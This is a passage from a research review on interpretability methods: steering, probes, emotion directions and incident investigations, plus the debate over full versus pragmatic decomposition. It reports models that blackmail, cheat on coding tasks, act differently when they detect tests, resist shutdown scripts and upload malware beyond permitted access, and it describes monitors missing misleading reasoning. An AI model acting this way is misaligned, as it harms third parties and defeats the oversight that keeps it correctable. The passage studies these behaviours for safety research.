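Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods. Its advantage was much smaller on familiar prompts, where the last-token probe did better on the price-range task (0.955 against 0.907) and confidence did slightly better on MMLU (0.810 against 0.785). Value probing was usually worse than counterfactual simulation in both conditions.

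Knowing where the causal variable is can also improve an ordinary probe. On IOI with names from another language, a probe trained on the causal variable scored 0.806, and one trained on the last token scored 0.607. On MMLU and UnlearnHP, the two probes scored almost the same. The last token can be as good a place to probe when it carries the causal variable.

However, a strong causal effect doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Subspaces with higher interchange intervention accuracy were generally better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, but this relationship disappeared as that accuracy approached 100%. Some early layers had strong causal effects but predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

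The method predicts only whether an answer is correct, not what a wrong answer will be or whether the model will do something harmful. It also needs verified examples and an algorithm that researchers have already identified. On MMLU, the only known mechanism was the one for handling the multiple-choice format, which may explain the small gains. The results also depend on how researchers score the output. For prices in a new currency format, scoring only the first few tokens gave 0.624, no better than confidence. The score of 0.856 required a rule for extracting the answer.

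The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes errors look easier to find than they would be in practice. With the new currency format, the model was right 91% of the time. A detector with an AUC-ROC of about 0.86 could flag roughly three quarters of the wrong answers, along with a fifth of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag about 68 wrong ones and 182 right ones, so most of the flagged answers would be right. The flags could still help someone choose which answers to check first.

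### Predicting which features will steer a model

Steering tests the prediction that adding or suppressing a feature will change behaviour in a particular way. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes how turning up a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. But Joshi and colleagues cite later work by Tan and colleagues (2024) in which a direction could be an accurate probe for a concept but fail to steer the model reliably. They also cite evidence that steering directions can be badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs.

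Part of the problem is that researchers often choose features by when they are active. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an earlier OpenAI method for studying why a model misbehaves after further training. The method starts by selecting the features whose activations changed most. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but a feature's activation can change a lot without affecting the model's answer.

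Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) examined whether a feature's connections to later features are a better guide to its effects. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both responded to green and raised the scores of similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The feature that changed the answer fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other fed into features for writing hexadecimal colour codes.

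The researchers used these connections to predict an effect on a prompt they had not yet tried. When they asked for the hexadecimal code for green instead, suppressing the feature that previously had no effect did change the answer, from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

They then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature would steer the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates by how likely they were to steer it. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

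| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| Activating text and the output words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Activating text and the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Connections helped more than output words did, but the improvement was modest. With five candidates, a score of 0.355 means the right feature ranked about 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for random ranking. Ten groups are too few to estimate how well the method would work in general. For now, researchers can use connections to decide which features to test first, but they still have to run the interventions.

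### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied steering to behaviours that matter for safety. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the most capable models. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write stories about characters who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over these stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed the main patterns found in neutral text, which gave one direction per emotion. They stress that a direction for an emotion concept is not evidence that the model feels anything.

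The study measured when each direction was active and, separately, what happened when the researchers added or subtracted it:

| Behaviour | Read out from the activations | Tested by steering |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences between activities | "Blissful" was more active for preferred activities (r = 0.71), and "hostile" for disliked ones (r = −0.74) | Adding "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303 |
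| Blackmail in a fictional company | "Desperate" was more active on prompts that led to more blackmail | Adding "desperate" raised the rate from 22% to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0% |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | In one transcript, "desperate" became more active as attempts failed | Moving from strong subtraction to strong addition of "desperate" raised the rate from about 5% to 70% |
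| Sycophancy (excessive agreement) | "Loving" was active on overly supportive passages | Adding "loving" increased sycophancy, and subtracting it increased harshness |
| Changes during later training | "Brooding" and "gloomy" became more active, and "exuberant" less so | No steering test of what caused the change |

Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's activity and the model's preferences predicted how much steering with that emotion would change those preferences (r = 0.85). But the vector added in this test was half the typical size of the residual stream's activations, ten times the relative strength used to get the blackmail rates in the table. A change that large might push the activations well outside their natural range.

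Steering also had effects that the emotions' names would not suggest. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Adding a little "angry" increased it. With more "angry" added, the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat, so the blackmail rate fell even though the behaviour was no better.

The results show that these directions can influence the model's behaviour. It is less clear how much they explain the differences between unsteered runs, where the evidence is correlational. A stronger test would be to replace the "desperate" activity in a run that led to blackmail with its value from a run that did not, and check whether the behaviour changes.

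A similar intervention may have a different effect in another model. In Sonnet 4.5, adding "calm" reduced both blackmail and cheating. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the later model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made that model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Adding frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. The findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different behaviours as well as different models. But a developer who copied the Sonnet 4.5 intervention to make Mythos Preview safer could have made it more dangerous.

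The same notes report that features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during some of these episodes, and conclude that the model was aware it was being deceptive. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since a feature for concealment might be active only because the situation involves concealment.

### Investigating incidents

In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, a public library of Python packages, while repeatedly writing that its environment was a simulation.

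Anthropic tested whether the model acted this way because it believed that nothing was real. It edited the transcripts, reran the models from the edited point, and measured how their actions changed. It ran similar tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model.

| Model | Edit to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | Stronger evidence that the system was real | It acknowledged that the system might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but continued about as often as before |
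| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the environment was real | It stopped in 100% of runs, compared with 14% after a neutral statement |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a long-established business | It engaged with the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
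| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It engaged with the target in 23% of runs, mostly just reading data |

These experiments are causal, although they change the text a model reads rather than its activations. They show that different information mattered to different models. Opus 4.7 already described its target as real, so further evidence of this made no difference, but evidence that it lacked permission did. Evidence that changed what Mythos 5 wrote about the system had little effect on what it did, unless the evidence was unambiguous.

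The experiments can't show which components carried this information. They also start partway through a transcript, so a model's earlier actions may influence what it does next. Anthropic tested reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Anthropic also used two tools to read the models' activations. One translates them into short written descriptions, and the other measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a given word. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these the first tool's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. The second tool detected signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated,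 compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

Anthropic calls this evidence weakly suggestive and notes that the first tool can invent details. None of the four methods in the investigation changed the activations, so Anthropic did not test whether these representations affect the model's actions. Anthropic placed more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

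### Comparing causal analysis with simpler tests

Internal analysis did not prevent these incidents. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 had reported that the model sometimes acted recklessly, and that internal analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. But the company's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted systems.

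Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could reproduce the problem with behavioural testing alone. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Huang and colleagues' approach, which relies on knowing a mechanism, would have been little help earlier because nobody had identified the task or the mechanism to check.

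Simple classifiers would also have detected the attacks. When Anthropic applied its cyberattack classifiers to three of the incidents, each one flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript. But the exercises involved attacking computers, so these classifiers flag permitted attacks too, and Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests. A separate monitor, meant to catch sabotage and recklessness, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning. Hiding this misleading reasoning from the monitor raised the share to about half, without any analysis of the model's components.

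Causal analysis may add more when a model's text shows no warning signs or when the model recognises that it is being tested. In the coding tasks, adding "desperate" to Sonnet 4.5 increased cheating even when the transcript showed no desperation. The final version of Sonnet 4.5 recognised the blackmail scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone, so Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version. In research Anthropic reported in May, Claude Haiku 4.5 also usually recognised the scenario and refused to take part, but adding one desperation feature made it blackmail. The feature's connections had distinguished it from others that looked similar. Ordinary testing would have missed this possibility, although the experiment doesn't show how often, if ever, the model would blackmail without steering.

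## Whether complete decomposition is the right goal

In the 2026 incidents, behavioural tests and simple classifiers often did as well as analysis of the models' internals, which raises the question of how much of a model researchers need to explain. By the end of that year, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal, while researchers at Goodfire had become more hopeful about getting one.

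### The case for complete explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a neural network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and that researchers can extract it. They reason that a network that does well on data it has never seen must have learned regularities in its training data. Regularities allow a shorter description, just as an equation and the starting conditions can replace an endless table of positions for an idealised pendulum. The network's internal representations, and its computations over them, capture these regularities and together form an account of how the network gets from input to output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal version of this account the ur-explanation.

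On this view, interpretability researchers are trying to recover something that already exists, so they can be wrong about it even when their explanation predicts every output. Knowing how a model reached an answer also matters for trust, because people can then judge the steps for themselves instead of having only the model's track record to rely on.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks memorise some answers and sometimes rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, and they call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They think mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. The conjecture matters because a short description isn't always a clear one. A zip file is shorter than the original document but much harder to read. If a model has a trillion weights, a description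 a thousandth as long is still far too long for anyone to read.

Cammarata offers some evidence for optimism. If superposition were right, a network short of neurons would start to combine unrelated concepts almost arbitrarily. He trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and did not see this. The smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. He also withdrew a well-known piece of evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a car detector that seemed to spread its signal across unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could reassemble it. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

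Cammarata concludes that researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits, using AI agents to run large-scale experiments, without first training a second model to untangle them. Tigges and colleagues add that the more strongly a neuron is active, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi share Cammarata's confidence that there is something legible to find in networks, but not his view of where it is. They expect the meaningful variables to be hidden things that researchers have to posit, as physicists posited subatomic particles, and generally not neurons.

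### Practical aims first

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse-engineering. They were disappointed by the progress that they and others had made, and they list several obstacles:

- Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to read.
- Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Larger ones find new concepts in what smaller ones had left as error, so the error isn't just noise.
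- Models now choose words at random, hold long conversations and use software tools, which makes the algorithm to be explained far more complicated.
- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough at the frontier.

Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating directly, such as recognising when they were being tested. The team also thought that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive within two to five years, and wanted its work to be useful by then.

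Their experience with SAEs in 2024 strongly influenced this decision. They spent months improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error but felt they had learned little about whether SAEs were useful. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the statement appeared, Nanda said that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what to look for. When researchers already have a concept in mind, SAEs work less well than linear probes and steering.

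The team now starts with a goal that matters for safety and looks for a task on current models that tracks progress towards it. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. Nanda and colleagues think ambitious work should continue as "one bet among several" and be judged by its results on such tasks.

A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but a complete account had proved difficult. The team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to its thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude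 models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is the growing number of incidents that need to be investigated and explained to the public.

Lindsey's team now relies heavily on tools that turn activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that uses two copies of a language model. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. According to Lindsey, such tools are becoming the basis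 of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Some safety researchers think this practical turn gives up too much. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Nanda and colleagues partly agree with Ngo. They want some researchers to do basic science, but expect that more than enough will choose it anyway because they enjoy it.

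### What causal tests still do

Neither team has given up causal experiments. What has changed is their purpose. A researcher attempting a full decomposition uses interventions to find components and connect them, while a practical project uses them mainly to check a hypothesis that may have come from anywhere. Nanda and colleagues give these examples:

| Observation | Hypothesis | Intervention | Result |
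|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in existing alignment tests | It behaved well because it recognised the tests | Subtract a direction for "this is a test" from its activations | It misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down | It was confused about which instruction came first | State in the prompt that shutdown takes priority | It always complied |
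| Some SAE features were active only for people or things the model knew about | These features help determine whether it tries to answer | Steer with the features | It invented answers, or said it didn't know the answers to simple questions |
| A reasoning model differed from its base model mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait" | The base model can backtrack but doesn't know when to | Let the base model write, and use the reasoning model to tell it when to backtrack | This recovered much of the reasoning model's performance |

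The Gemini experiment changed only the prompt. Nanda and colleagues used to think that working with a model's internals was inherently more rigorous, but they no longer do. They also prefer tests whose results make sense without interpretability jargon. They consider it better evidence to show that a vector built from prompts about testing makes a model more likely to blackmail someone than to show that an SAE feature is "causally meaningful".

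The new text-based tools need such tests as much as SAEs did. An activation can be reconstructed well from a description that contains false claims, because the training doesn't directly reward truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, including changes to the prompt. *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), from Anthropic, describes an improved version of another tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens relies on gradients, so it is more closely connected to cause and effect, although a gradient covers only small changes. Ayonrinde led that project, so the same people sometimes work on both sides of this debate.

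### One behaviour, many internal arrangements

Other critics doubt that researchers could reliably predict a network's behaviour even if they knew its structure. Philosophers call a state multiply realisable if different physical systems can produce it. For example, an octopus and a person might both feel pain despite having very different brains. The critics argue that a neural network's behaviours can also arise from different internal arrangements. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, later layers typically restored about 70% of the output lost when one layer was removed, even though the model had not been trained with random deletions, which would encourage backup pathways. Research on disguised activations likewise suggests that a model can behave harmfully while its internal activity looks harmless to a monitor. If many internal arrangements can produce a behaviour, researchers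 can't rule it out by checking that one of them is absent.

This is a strong argument against relying on a monitor that checks for only one pattern. It is a weaker argument against complete decomposition, because an unchanged network's backup pathways are all in its weights, so a complete account would include them. The main difficulty is that such an account would be much longer than a description of the usual pathway. Further training can also rearrange the network, so an account of one version may not apply to the next.

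Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a broader objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare AI models with other complex systems, such as the weather and the human mind, which scientists understand largely through high-level patterns rather than by following every small part. They doubt anyone could compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation a person could grasp, and would rather start from high-level representations and work down.

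Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede part of this objection. They describe neural networks as a prime example of the pitfalls of reductionism, since researchers know every part exactly and still don't understand the whole. But the comparison with weather isn't an argument against causal explanation in general, because forecasters have long used a causal model with coarse variables: equations for how pressure, temperature and wind affect one another. Causal abstraction looks for the same kind of model of a network. The objection is most convincing against the hope that cataloguing neurons will be enough to understand a network.

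### Knowing when a success will carry over

Joshi and colleagues argue that practical success also needs an explanation of when it will generalise, and two examples in the table show why. Clarifying the prompt always stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting shutdown, but in later work by Palisade, another research group, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with a clarified prompt. Nanda and colleagues guess that models specialised for coding may treat a shutdown script as a puzzle to solve, but they couldn't investigate this because the Codex models are closed.

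The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 leaves a similar gap. Several directions completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not make it blackmail anyone. Perhaps the model still suspected a test and these directions only stopped it from writing that down. Or perhaps the direction that did lead to blackmail contained something that directly encourages bad behaviour. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it unlikely. Joshi and colleagues would say that a test of what the model writes can't distinguish these directions, so the researchers need a further intervention that can. For instance, they could apply the direction that led to blackmail in conversations where the model doesn't suspect a test. If the model misbehaved more there too, the direction would be doing more than removing a suspicion.

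In practice, the two groups' advice overlaps. Nanda and colleagues also tell researchers to ask how a practical task might mislead them and to try different data. They warn that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching only models that write "I should lie now". Joshi and colleagues add the hope of a guarantee that, if its assumptions are met, holds for a model of any size. This would save researchers from repeating every experiment.

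### Are partial accounts enough for safety decisions?

Whether a decomposition needs to be complete depends on the decision it informs. Anthropic's researchers understood very little of what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5, yet they needed only one steering direction to show that a misbehaviour rate of 0% could not be taken at face value. A partial account can give someone a reason to investigate, delay a release or distrust a test.

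Showing that a model has no dangerous tendency is much harder with a partial account. Nanda considers it too narrow to hope that researchers will reverse-engineer a model fully enough to be sure it contains no deception. He may be right that the hope is unrealistic, but people deciding whether to release a model would still like that assurance. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's internal analyses of Mythos 5 pointed to the right kind of problem before release but did not show how severe it could be.

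Nanda and colleagues think networks have a prominent, legible structure that drives most behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. They are willing to leave the tail unexplained. Whether that is safe depends on whether dangerous behaviour comes from the tail, and current evidence doesn't settle this. Goodfire found that a model loses little when its weaker neurons are switched off, but this result is an average over text, so a rare but serious failure might barely affect it. testingthewaters suggests that, at minimum, an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Researchers could apply this standard to both complete and partial explanations.

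Nobody knows yet whether a complete decomposition would do better, because none exists for a general-purpose language model. Even the decomposition of a 67-million-parameter model left out much of what the model learned late in training.

### Does automation remove the cost barrier?

Automation has already removed some of the labour. Agents can describe more neurons than any human team could, and in December 2025 Nanda and colleagues counted automated investigation among the field's successes. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so anyone who rejected complete decomposition because of the labour has reason to reconsider.

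But most of the obstacles on DeepMind's list don't come from a shortage of labour. Agents can ablate more combinations of components to deal with self-repair, but the number of combinations grows far faster than the resources available to test them. More labour doesn't by itself remove an SAE's error either. Agents also still misinterpret results, for example by mistaking a correlated signal for a cause, and these mistakes would be difficult to find among millions of descriptions. Automation reduces the labour needed for practical projects too, so it doesn't clearly favour either side.

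A very long explanation is also hard for people to use. They could ask an agent to read it and answer their questions, but they would then be trusting the agent mainly because of its track record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi did not want people to have to trust a model on that basis.

### Do better units remove the ambiguity?

Better units remove some of the disagreement between analysts. Analysts who use neurons all start from the same components. If Cammarata is right that concepts share a neuron for a reason, these analysts should also agree more often about what each neuron does.

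Explanations that use the same neurons as components may still differ on how those neurons work together. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations for one tiny network, using neurons as their units. The OR example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also has rival circuits, even though its two components are as clean as possible.

There is reason to expect ambiguity in learned units too, because, as Joshi and colleagues (2025) point out, it is mathematically impossible to recover a system's underlying variables from unlabelled observations alone without further assumptions. Extra structure in the data can help. They train a type of autoencoder on pairs of texts that differ in one or more concepts, and prove that it recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. It still can't separate concepts that always change together.

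It would therefore help to test Goodfire's claims for agreement between explanations as well as legibility. Several teams could independently explain the same behaviour in the same model in terms of its neurons, then predict the results of interventions that none of them had tried. If their predictions agreed and were correct, the remaining differences between their explanations would matter much less.
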